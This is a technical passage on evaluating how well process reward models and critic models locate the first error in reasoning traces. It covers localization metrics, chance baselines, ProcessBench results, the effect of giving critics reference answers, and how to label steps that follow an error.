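Metallaxis and MUSE make small changes to the code and record how these affect the test results. BugLocator compares the wording of a bug report with the source files. Of these four techniques, MUSE ranked the most faults first, but it has the worst EXAM score because it ranked the other faults very low. BugLocator put only three faults in its top ten but still has a better EXAM score than MUSE.

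The EXAM score also depends on which lines count as candidates. Silva and colleagues tested tools for Dafny, a language whose compiler tries to prove that a program meets its specification. One of their baselines lists the lines of the failing method in random order. It scores 0.483 within that method, about what chance would give. Over the whole file, the same list scores about 0.19, because the rest of the file now counts as code the programmer can skip. SNAP, a technique that looks for suspicious program states, scored 0.359 within methods on the programs for which it returned a ranking. That is better than random order, but its whole-file score of 0.212 is slightly worse than the baseline's.

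The same could happen with traces. If every solution began with three sentences restating the problem, and a PRM always gave those sentences high scores, its EXAM score would improve even if it got no better at finding mathematical errors.

### Ranking the steps of a trace

In the previous section, the invented scores for steps 0 to 4 of the cosine trace were 0.97, 0.93, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.30. From lowest score to highest, the steps are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the true first error, step 2, ranks third of five.

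| Measure | This ranking | Average for random order |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0 | 20% |
| Top-3 | 1 | 60% |
| EXAM score (r / n) | 60% | 60% |
| Rank | 3 | 3 |
| Wasted effort | 2 | 2 |
| Average precision | 0.33 | 0.46 |

By most of these measures, the PRM does no better than random order, and by average precision it does worse. If we instead rank the steps by the size of the drop in score, step 2 comes first and every measure reaches its best value.

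A perfect PRM that judges whole prefixes would give the trace 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The last three steps tie as most suspicious, so the expected rank of step 2 is 2 and its worst rank is 3. Kim and colleagues' tie rule would give this PRM the same rank as random order. Researchers should therefore rank steps by the probability that each is the *first* error, using the position formula from the previous section, or, for a prefix model, by the drop in score.

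Top-N is also much less demanding for short traces. In a six-step trace, Top-5 excludes only one step, so a random ranking succeeds 83% of the time. More than a third of the faulty GSM8K traces in ProcessBench have fewer than five steps, and for these Top-5 accuracy is always 100%. Top-1 is the most informative for most traces. Top-2 may also be useful if a person will check the suggestions.

### What guessing would score

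The simplest baseline picks a step at random. The table shows how often this would succeed if the first error were equally likely to be at any step.

| Steps in trace | Exact step | Within one step | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 17% | 44% | 50% | 83% |
| 9 | 11% | 31% | 33% | 56% |
| 14 | 7% | 20% | 21% | 36% |

The chance rate for a set of traces is the average of the individual traces' chance rates. For example, a trace of 4 steps and a trace of 12 have chance rates of 25% and 8.3%, which average 16.7%. Using their average length of 8 steps would incorrectly give 12.5%.

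However, first errors are not spread evenly across steps. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of them are at steps 0 to 3 in GSM8K and MATH, and at steps 1 to 5 in the two harder sets. A second baseline should therefore always pick the early step where first errors are most common in a separate set of labelled traces. If a quarter of first errors were at step 1, this baseline would be right on 25% of faulty traces, regardless of their length or content.

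First errors come early partly because a faulty solution can contain several errors. The faulty medical solutions have 9.6 steps on average, of which 3.3 are wrong. If those errors were placed at random, the first would still be at about step 2.5, well before the middle.

A correction for chance makes results on different traces easier to compare:

corrected score = (L − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here L is the measured localization rate. The corrected score, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance, 1 for perfect localization and negative below chance. An L of 40% gives a corrected score of 0.25 on five-step traces and 0.33 on ten-step traces. If always picking one early step succeeds 25% of the time, using that as the chance rate gives 0.20 in both cases.

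The chance rate must account for every answer the task allows. In ProcessBench, a model can output "no error" for a faulty trace, which counts as a miss. If it does so for 40% of the faulty ten-step traces and picks a random step in the rest, its expected accuracy on these traces is 6%, not the 10% it would get by always picking a random step.

*Robo2Process* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand the progress of robot tasks, already compares models by a chance-normalized score. Among its 11 open-source baselines, models with higher scores tended to make smaller errors on a separate test of reward prediction.

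Accepting a neighbouring step as correct raises the chance rate, though it seems reasonable because annotators often disagree by one step. In a k-step trace, a random pick is within one step of the error in (3k − 2) / k² of cases, or 52% when k is 5. Suppose a PRM is exactly right on 40% of traces and within one step on 60%. Moving from exact match to within one step lowers its chance-corrected score from 0.25 to 0.17 for five-step traces, but raises it from 0.33 to 0.42 for nine-step traces. Always picking the middle of five steps does better than random, landing within one step 60% of the time. Accepting only the steps labelled as defensible raises the chance rate less.

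Guessing also gives a baseline for the ProcessBench F1. Suppose a guesser answers "no error" a quarter of the time and otherwise picks a random step. On nine-step traces, E is 8.3%, C is 25% and F1 is 12.5. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, one of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested, scored 13.8 on OlympiadBench traces, which average just under nine steps. If a quarter of errors were at one early step, a guesser who picked that step two thirds of the time and otherwise answered "no error" would score 22, close to Skywork-PRM-7B's 22.9 on OlympiadBench.

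A badly chosen threshold explains little of that result. When Zheng and colleagues also used the test labels to choose the best threshold for each problem set, Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 rose only to 27.1 on OlympiadBench, and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. Its scores evidently separated sound steps from faulty ones poorly on hard problems.

### Where PRMs and critics stand in late 2026

The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues with the comparison Zhang, Jiao and colleagues published in November 2026. The years in the table refer to the models.

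| Model | Type | Average F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B (2024) | PRM | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (2024) | PRM | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | PRM | 74.3 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | PRM | 75.8 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Critic | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
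| o1-mini (2024) | Critic | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

PRMs have improved almost entirely on hard problems. Between Skywork-PRM-7B and GPRM-14B, F1 rose by 4 points on GSM8K and by 54 on Omni-MATH. GPRM-14B does about equally well on all four sets. GPRM and GenPRM both write an analysis before judging a step, so they use more computation than the 2024 PRMs.

The highest average for a PRM is 78.3, reached in early 2025 by the 72-billion-parameter model that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on filtered labels. The November 2026 comparison leaves this model out, so the table makes the highest average look more recent than it is. In September 2026, Gan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from the same family, had the best overall result in their comparison, although their own PRM beat it on MATH. Recent progress has mainly been in reducing model size, and the 4-billion-parameter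 version of GPRM scores 74.3.

A difference of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Given the number of traces in each set, sampling error alone gives GPRM-14B's average a margin of about 1.7 points in either direction, so its 1.5-point lead over GenPRM-7B could be chance. Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of gap by repeatedly resampling the traces, and could not distinguish their medical PRM, which scored 55.3, from two mathematical PRMs that scored 56.5 and 56.7.

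It is less clear how well critics now perform, because the November 2026 comparison still uses critics from 2024. Even so, o1-mini scores about 12 points higher than GPRM-14B. Newer models solve much harder problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A current critic would very probably beat o1-mini's 87.9, but the comparison does not measure the gap between today's best PRMs and today's best critics.

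### Whether the benchmark still measures localization

Models may have seen the test material during training. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that this overlap rewards memory as well as skill, and that hard items from outside the training data then provide most of the useful information. ProcessBench takes its problems from four public test sets, and its error labels have been public since its release. A model that remembers a problem's solution can check a trace more easily, even if it has never seen that trace.

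PRM training data can also overlap with the test set. PRM800K and ProcessBench share some problems, so Zheng and colleagues removed the shared ones before training their PRM. Anyone else who trains on PRM800K needs to do the same.

Memorized step labels can't explain every good result. Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained their PRM only on medical step labels, and its average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 10.8 to 55.3. The underlying language model may have seen ProcessBench's mathematics problems earlier, but any such exposure came before the medical training, when its F1 was still below what random guessing would achieve. Fresh problems with new traces and labels would be a cleaner test.

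Flaws in the source problems are a smaller concern. The *AI Index Report* cites a review that judged 42% of GSM8K questions invalid. That rate is unlikely to apply to ProcessBench's labels, since experts read each trace step by step and rarely found a sound one whose answer had been marked wrong. An ambiguous question could still make the first error debatable.

The other threat is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest achievable score. If they are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. Its index, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out in full, compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n items:

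index = exp(−(Δ / SE)²), where Δ = s₁ − s₅ and SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Values near 1 indicate saturation. The five best PRM averages covered in this report are 78.3, 75.8, 74.3, 74.3 and 73.5, which give an index of 0.69, at the top of the "moderate" range. Replacing the lowest score with o1-mini's 87.9 reduces the index to 0.03, which counts as low. These values are rough because the formula is meant for a simple proportion, and F1 is not one. They also depend heavily on the formula's use of √n, which makes 3,400 traces count as only 58. Using n instead would make the index for the PRMs practically zero.

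PRMs therefore look closer to stagnation than to saturation, because o1-mini's score shows that higher scores are possible. Critics may instead be close to saturation. If they now score in the mid-90s, their remaining misses could mostly reflect doubtful labels, and further gains would be weak evidence of better localization. Experts could check this by rereading the traces where several strong critics agree with one another but not with the label.

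## Detecting a wrong solution without finding the error

Before ProcessBench, researchers mostly evaluated PRMs by best-of-N, which depends only on whether the chosen solution has the right final answer. A PRM can therefore do well by judging only the final answer. Some error-detection tests have a similar weakness, because they count a flag on any step of a faulty solution as a success.

### Why best-of-N can favour the worse error finder

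Zhang and colleagues trained the same model separately on four sources of step labels and ran both kinds of test on the resulting PRMs. For best-of-N, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and each PRM chose the solution whose step scores had the highest product.

| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 65.9 | 40.1 |
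| Critic model | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Majority vote, no PRM | 66.2 | – |

The first three PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but this is not strong evidence by itself. The gap between the first and third is one point, and about two thirds of it comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. The Math-Shepherd PRM is also last on both tests. Still, none of the four beats a majority vote, so best-of-8 would give little reason to prefer any of them.

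Other models in the same paper show this more clearly. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B has the same best-of-8 accuracy as the PRM trained on human labels, 64.9, but less than half its F1 (26.6 against 56.5). An outcome reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, scored 68.9 in best-of-8, slightly below the 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered labels, which scored 69.3. When Zhang and colleagues made the outcome model score each prefix separately, its F1 was 38.9, about half the PRM's 78.3. With 64 candidates per problem instead of eight, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, the outcome model scored higher than the PRM, 60.5 to 59.2.

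Zhang and colleagues trace the mismatch to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Suppose three of eight candidate solutions have the right answer, but all three contain a wrong step. A PRM that finds every error will give all eight a low score. If it then picks among them at random, it will pick a right answer 37.5% of the time. A PRM that misses the wrong steps but recognizes a plausible answer could pick a right one every time.

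Generating more candidates doesn't get rid of solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions that best-of-N and similar methods selected. Accuracy was higher when judged by the final answer than when judged by the whole solution. This gap remained as the number of candidates grew, and also when a PRM guided the search step by step. These flawed solutions were more common on harder benchmarks. The experiments did not include models that reason at length before answering, which may behave differently.

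In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the input a PRM needs to choose well. They hid parts of the input from two Skywork PRMs and chose among 16 candidate solutions using only the score of the last remaining step. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks. A single solution, chosen without a PRM, scored 64.4.

| What the PRM saw | 1.5-billion-parameter PRM | 7-billion-parameter PRM |
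|---|---|---|
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Question and second half of the steps | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 64.7 |

Hiding the question lowered performance by at most 0.4 points, while hiding the second half of the steps removed nearly all the benefit of using a PRM. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on whether they are coherent, not on whether they follow from the question.

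That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results support. The identity in step 2 of the cosine trace is false whatever the question is, so a PRM could find that error without seeing the question. Hiding the second half of a solution also hides the final answer and any errors in that half. With a weaker solver, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, hiding the question reduced a different PRM's eight-point gain by about two points. The experiment does show that a PRM can do well in best-of-N without being able to detect misreadings of the problem.

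### Low scores on the final step

If a PRM mainly judges the answer, its scores should react most at the last step, where the answer usually appears. Zhang and colleagues checked which step each PRM scored lowest. For four published PRMs (both versions of EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), this was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for the two PRMs that the team trained on filtered labels.

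The lowest score most influences which solution a PRM chooses, whether one multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. In these four PRMs, the final step often has the lowest score and so decides which solution is chosen. Zhang and colleagues argue that optimizing PRMs for best-of-N has turned them into something close to outcome reward models.

The first of two other possible explanations is that a PRM that judges whole prefixes *should* give its lowest score at the end. The invented scores for the cosine trace are lowest there, even though their largest drop is at the true error.

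The other explanation is the training labels. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B learned from rollouts, and both versions of EurusPRM learned from labels for whole solutions, so the training signal for all three came from final answers. The PRM that Jia and colleagues trained with the maximum rule became an outcome model for this reason alone.

A more informative check would use faulty traces whose first error comes early and record whether the score drops most at that error or at the answer. A working prefix PRM would pass even if its score were always lowest at the end.

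The best way of combining the scores also depends on the labels. Zhang and colleagues' PRMs trained on rollouts chose solutions best with the last score alone, while those trained on labels from people or a critic did better with the product or the minimum. The published Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B does not fit this pattern, since it got 64.1 with the last score and 64.2 with the product. Best-of-N with only the last score does not test the earlier scores.

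### Right answers with a wrong step

Anyone with the reference answer can identify many faulty traces without reading them. The table shows how well this would work on ProcessBench, using the counts that Zheng and colleagues published.

| Problem set | Traces with a right answer | Of these, traces with an error | Share of all faulty traces that an answer check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 97% |
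| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 84% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 76% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 66% |

Over the whole benchmark, the answer check flags 1,700 of 2,221 faulty traces and never flags an error-free one. Its score is high partly because Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The check would still have an F1 of 0 on ProcessBench, which requires the exact step where the first error occurs. If it also guessed the same early step in every trace with a wrong answer, and that guess was right a quarter of the time, it would find the exact error in about 16% of faulty traces on Omni-MATH and accept every sound one, for an F1 of 28. Skywork-PRM-7B, which was not given the correct answer, scored 21.0.

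Withholding the reference answer does not fully prevent this shortcut, because a strong critic can solve the problem itself and compare answers. Traces with a wrong step but a right final answer are the best test. The matching answers suggest that the trace is sound, so the critic can find the error only by checking the steps.

Zhang and colleagues report how often several PRMs found the exact error in faulty traces that reached the right answer. Subtracting these traces from the results for all faulty traces gives the rate for those with a wrong answer. Each pair of figures in the table lists the rate for wrong-answer traces first, then the rate for right-answer traces. The table omits GSM8K, which has only seven right-answer traces with an error.

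| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 21% / 10% | 8% / 4% | 5% / 1% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47% / 27% | 19% / 14% | 14% / 13% |
| Trained on human labels | 48% / 50% | 37% / 32% | 31% / 28% |
| Trained on filtered labels (7B) | 68% / 68% | 58% / 48% | 55% / 56% |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found errors at most half as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. For the PRMs trained on human and filtered labels, whether the answer was right made little difference on MATH and Omni-MATH, and a difference of 5 to 10 points on OlympiadBench. This is good evidence that the better PRMs do more than judge the final answer, something their best-of-8 results could not have shown.

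### Checking physics solutions with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues measured directly how much a critic gains from seeing the answer. Their 237 traces are solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions. Of the traces, 130 are sound, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but contain an error. The critics were eight prompted language models, none of them a PRM, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to the much stronger Fable 5.

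Each critic checked every trace twice, once without the reference answer and once with it. When given the answer, the critic was told that it was known to be correct, and warned that a solution with a correct answer can still contain a false step. The main measure of detection was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty traces that the critic flagged and the share of sound traces that it accepted. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the eight critics.

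| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Sound traces accepted | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Faulty traces: exact step flagged | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| Faulty traces: later step flagged | 0.209 | 0.347 |
| Faulty traces: earlier step flagged | 0.147 | 0.110 |
| Faulty traces: missed | 0.383 | 0.165 |

When given the answer, the critics missed far fewer faulty traces, but many of the new flags came after the true error. Among the faulty traces they flagged, the share in which they identified the exact step rose only from about 42% to 45%. On the cosine trace, a late flag would mark step 4, the conclusion that n = 28, as the error. It would count as a successful detection, but someone who followed it would look in the wrong place. Yeadon and colleagues note that the late flags are consistent with a critic working backwards from the conclusion, but their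 experiment doesn't prove this is the cause.

High balanced accuracy doesn't show that a critic can locate errors. A rule that only compares answers, and never locates an error, flags all 83 wrong-answer traces and nothing else. It therefore catches 83 of 107 faulty traces (0.776) and accepts every sound one, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. None of the eight critics scored that high without the answer.

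The improvement came from faulty traces with wrong final answers, where seeing the reference answer raised the share flagged by 0.299. All eight critics then flagged between 86% and 99% of these traces, and Qwen3-32B came within three points of Fable 5, despite being close to chance without the answer. On the 24 traces that contained an error but reached the right answer, the share flagged changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), so seeing the answer probably didn't help there and may have hurt.

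Yeadon and colleagues also showed each critic its own earlier verdict and then revealed the answer. The critics then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had accepted, but only 18.0% of the accepted traces that reached the right answer despite an error. They also withdrew some correct flags. The procedure still gave the best exact localization of any condition (0.418), so making a critic commit to a verdict first may be a better way to use a trusted answer.

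In the condition closest to how an ordinary PRM works, the critics received one step at a time, without later steps or a reference answer. Exact localization fell from 0.261 to 0.196. Asking for a separate verdict on each step may explain part of this drop, because it gives a critic more chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the error.

### Swapping the reference answer

The comparison above involves different traces, and those with wrong answers may contain more obvious errors. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each trace the same and changed only the answer they presented as correct. They used seven of the critics, leaving out Kimi K3 because its interface did not let them turn off random variation in its output.

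In one version, they took 82 traces with wrong answers and told the critic that each trace's answer was correct. For the cosine trace, the critic would be told that the answer is known to be 28. The share of traces flagged was 0.659 lower than when the critic was given the true answer. It was also 0.389 lower than when the critic was given no answer, so the false answer itself made the critic less likely to flag a trace.

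The false answer also swayed stronger critics. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of these traces when it saw no answer and 27% when it saw the false one, and Fable 5 went from 83% to 19%. In 177 cases, a critic identified the exact first error when it saw no answer. The same critics accepted the trace in 2 of those cases when shown the true answer and in 98 when shown the false one.

The other version used 50 sound traces and presented as correct a wrong answer taken from another model's solution to the same question. The share flagged rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new flags (82.9%), the critics blamed a step inside the reasoning instead of the conclusion. In the cosine problem, the equivalent would be a critic who believes the answer is 28 and so objects to the correct identity cos 208° = cos 152° in a sound solution that reaches 152. These flags look like the result of checking the steps, but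 the critics had accepted the same steps when they saw the true answer.

It can be reasonable to trust an answer described as known to be correct, and to doubt a solution that contradicts it. But a test that supplies the answer does not separate this trust from the ability to check an argument. False answers also occur outside the experiment, since some of the benchmark's own reference answers were faulty. A model that repeats one of them would unintentionally recreate the first version of the experiment.

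The swap results are the strongest part of the study because they compare each trace with itself, the results for all seven critics moved in the same direction, and the 82 traces only need to have a wrong final answer, which is easy to check. The result for traces that contain an error but reach the right answer is much less certain. With only 24 such traces, a rate near 50% for a single critic has a margin of about plus or minus 20 points. The lead author had to decide where the error was in 16 of them. The annotators also had the reference answer, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in traces that matched it.

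Most of those 24 errors had little bearing on the answer. Eight were in an abandoned line of thought or were later repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that happened not to change the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two. One question was, in part, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the *amplitude* falls. That is a different quantity, but the frequency falls too, so the answer was correct. None of the 24 errors would count under the decisive-error definition, because the traces do not end in failure.

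The study's findings apply most directly to critics and to benchmarks that give critics the reference answer. The study does not measure PRMs, which normally receive no reference answer.

### Keeping the conclusion from deciding the result

A test of error finding should withhold the reference answer from the model, even if the annotators had it. If researchers also test a critic with the answer, they should report that result separately and repeat the test with a different answer in its place. A large change in the verdicts on the same traces would show that the critic relies heavily on the answer.

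Traces that reach the right answer despite an error need their own line in the results, next to the false-alarm rate on sound traces. In the physics experiment, DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 97% of faulty traces but accepted only 8% of sound ones. ProcessBench has 521 right-answer traces with an error, enough to reduce the 20-point margin of error to about four points.

Evaluations should report localization scores beside detection scores, ideally with early, exact, late and missed flags listed separately. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting step-level F1 or PRMScore alongside accuracy at judging final answers, because the two measure different abilities. Including the answer-only rule as a baseline would show how much of a detection score can be achieved without reading the steps.

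Software engineers largely avoid this problem because their localization studies start from a failing test, so a tool gets no credit for detecting that the program is faulty. Researchers could do the same for traces by telling the critic that the trace contains an error and asking only which step it is in. For a PRM, they could remove "no error" from the possible positions and choose the most probable remaining position, which requires no new scores. The results would measure localization alone, and comparing them with the ordinary results would show how many errors a model missed only because it classified the trace as correct.

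## How an early error affects the steps after it

A fault in a program often produces a wrong value well before anyone sees a wrong result. For the result to be wrong, the faulty line has to run and leave a wrong value in the program's state, and that value has to last until the output. In the four-line cosine program, the faulty line, line 3, never runs when a = 40. When a = 270, it runs but happens to produce the right value. When a = 568, it turns 208 into 28 instead of 152, and line 4 returns the 28. The programmer first sees the problem at line 4, even though that line is correct.

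A wrong value can also have no effect on the final result. Suppose another program calls this one only to check whether n is even. It will always get the right result, because the right and wrong values from line 3 add up to 180, so they are either both even or both odd.

The cosine trace is similar. The false identity appears in step 2, but someone with the answer key would first notice the problem at step 4, where n = 28. The error makes only step 4 false, because the equation in step 3 is true regardless of step 2.

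### Labelling the steps after an error

Researchers label such steps in several ways, and the differences are clearest when the solver notices its mistake. Suppose the trace continues:

- Step 5: But cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so step 2 was wrong. The right identity is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152°.
- Step 6: Therefore n = 152.

Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that Lightman and colleagues and Luo and colleagues train on a faulty solution only up to its first error. They prefer to label a later step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error ("error propagation") and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach ("error cessation").

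Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use another rule in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings. They told their language-model annotators to mark a false claim only if the final answer contains it or a later step uses it to derive that answer.

| Labelling rule | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
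| Training data cut at the first error | wrong | – | – | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Zhao and colleagues, taken literally | right | right | right | right | right |

A PRM trained on the labels of Uesato and colleagues should keep its scores low through the end of the trace, even though the final answer is right. Most of the "wrong" labels in its training data fall on steps other than the original mistake. Each annotator marked one place per solution, and the researchers expanded 1,560 of these annotations into 9,856 step labels. A PRM can match many of those labels by recognizing late symptoms, such as an implausible answer, without learning to recognize the original mistake.

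If each solution in the training data is cut off after its first error, every "wrong" label marks a first error. But the PRM then never sees the steps that follow an error, so nothing in training determines how it scores them. Those scores can still affect the rating of a whole solution if it is calculated by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one.

A PRM trained under Yang and colleagues' rules learns to judge whether the current line of reasoning is sound, so its scores can rise again at step 5. A PRM trained on Zhao and colleagues' labels would learn to overlook mistakes that the solver later corrects.

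What counts as a good PRM depends on how it should score the steps after an error. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues present example traces in which their PRM's score drops at the first error and stays low, and they criticize a rival PRM for giving high scores after a fatal error. Yang and colleagues, however, want high scores for later steps if those steps repair the error.

Zhao and colleagues also label each wrong step by type, and they give a propagated error the same type as the error that caused it. If a model reports a dog's bark that isn't there and later uses it to choose an answer, both steps count as "existence errors", even though the second is a faulty conclusion rather than a mishearing. Existence errors make up 32% of the benchmark's wrong steps and reasoning errors 9%. These shares depend partly on how many later steps each type affects, so they don't show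 how often each type is the original error.

### One mistake, seven chances to be right

Suppose a ten-step trace has three sound steps, then one error, then six steps that depend on it. If all six count as wrong, a PRM can correctly flag six of the seven wrong steps without finding the first error. The table compares a PRM that misses the first error but flags every step after it with one that flags only the first error.

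| | Flags only the six dependent steps | Flags only the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Steps judged correctly | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PRMScore on this trace | 89 | 38 |
| First error located | no | yes |

The PRM that fails to find the first error gets a much better step-level score than the other PRM. PRMScore does not account for six of the seven wrong steps sharing one cause.

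Dependent steps also make it easier to detect that a trace contains an error. If a PRM flags each wrong step independently with probability 0.3 and never flags a sound one, it flags at least one step in 1 − 0.7⁷ = 92% of traces with seven wrong steps, but it flags the original error in only 30%. Without the dependent steps, both figures would be 30%.

Zhao and colleagues report separate scores for finding the first error and for finding all errors, with critic models that listened to the recordings.

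| Critic | First error | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.6 | 44.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 18.5 | 43.5 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 53.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 54.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.5 | 74.8 |

On all errors, Phi-4-Multimodal looks no better than guessing, yet its first-error score is seven times the random one. Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni swap places between the two columns. Gemini-3-Flash seems to do better on all errors, but most of that score is available by chance. With the correction for guessing from the section on metrics, its scores become about 0.63 for the first error and 0.55 for all errors. (This is only a rough comparison, since PRMScore is not a simple proportion.)

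Error propagation also makes step-level results look more precise than they are. The benchmark has 9,693 wrong steps in 3,872 traces, and results for wrong steps in the same trace are often correlated. A margin of error that treats these steps as independent will be too narrow. Researchers should resample whole traces rather than individual steps, and could give each original error a total weight of one, however many steps depend on it.

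### When the solver repairs its own error

Steps 5 and 6 above are typical of reasoning models, which write long traces and often recheck their work. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped 1,260 traces from five models. QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems averaged 456 steps, many of them shorter than a sentence. The traces averaged 19.1 local checks, in which the model questioned a recent step, and only 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a local check led to an explicit correction, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one, and much more likely to contribute to a correct final answer.

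Lee and colleagues also found that reasoning models don't use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. This may be somewhat overstated, because a language model identified the links between steps, and any link it missed could make a wrong step look unused. Its links matched human ones with an F1 of only 0.65. Still, the finding means that the first error in a long trace is often not the one that affects the final answer.

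Suppose the solver finds the right identity in step 5 but then miscalculates 360 − 208 as 142. The first error is still in step 2, but the answer is wrong because of the subtraction. A person sent to step 2 would find a mistake that the solver had already corrected.

Yang and colleagues tested how PRMs handle errors that the solver then corrects. They collected solutions with correct final answers, some with no errors and some with corrected errors, and measured how often each PRM judged the solution correct.

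| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

They treat the drop as a weakness, and it is one for best-of-N, because the PRM will reject good answers. But the solutions in the right-hand column do contain wrong steps, so the PRM that rejects 73% of them would do best of the three in a test of whether a trace contains any error.

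Their own PRM, trained on 1.7 million examples labelled under the two new rules, reached an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best of the others. The test labels follow the same rules as its training labels, so some advantage was to be expected.

Discarding the labels after the first error is a better test of the rules. When the researchers did this, best-of-64 accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 79.2% to 78.0%. It returned to 79.2% when they added more solutions to make up for the lost labels. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the PRM with the later labels stayed ahead by only two problems. So the later labels mostly seem to help by supplying more training data per solution, and the experiment doesn't measure whether they help the PRM find the first error.

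### The case for scoring only the first error

Jia and colleagues argue that once a solution contains an error, the correctness of each later step is ill-defined, because the steps inherit the error. A later step such as "n = 28" can be both a sound inference from the steps before it and a false statement, which makes it hard to label. Scoring only the first error avoids this problem. It also gives every faulty trace the same weight and prevents a PRM from earning credit for flagging the error's consequences.

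The argument is convincing for short solutions like those in ProcessBench, where solvers rarely backtrack. Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction. In long traces, the first-error rule can single out a harmless mistake, as in the example with 142, and it misses any second mistake unrelated to the first.

Benchmarks of long traces could keep the first-error score and add a second score for finding the earliest error that the solver never repairs and that the final answer depends on. In short traces without repairs, that error would usually be the first one. Labelling it requires knowing which steps depend on which, a problem software engineers have worked on since the early 1980s.

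### Following dependences back from the symptom

In 1982, Mark Weiser described how programmers debug by starting at the symptom of a failure and working backwards through whatever influenced it. Program slicing automates this, as Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Locating Faults with Program Slicing*. A tool draws an arrow from each statement to those it depends on, either because they set a value it uses (data dependence) or because they decide whether it runs (control dependence). The slice contains every statement reachable from the symptom by following the arrows. A static slice includes everything that might influence the symptom, while a dynamic slice includes only what did influence it in one failing run, which makes it much smaller.

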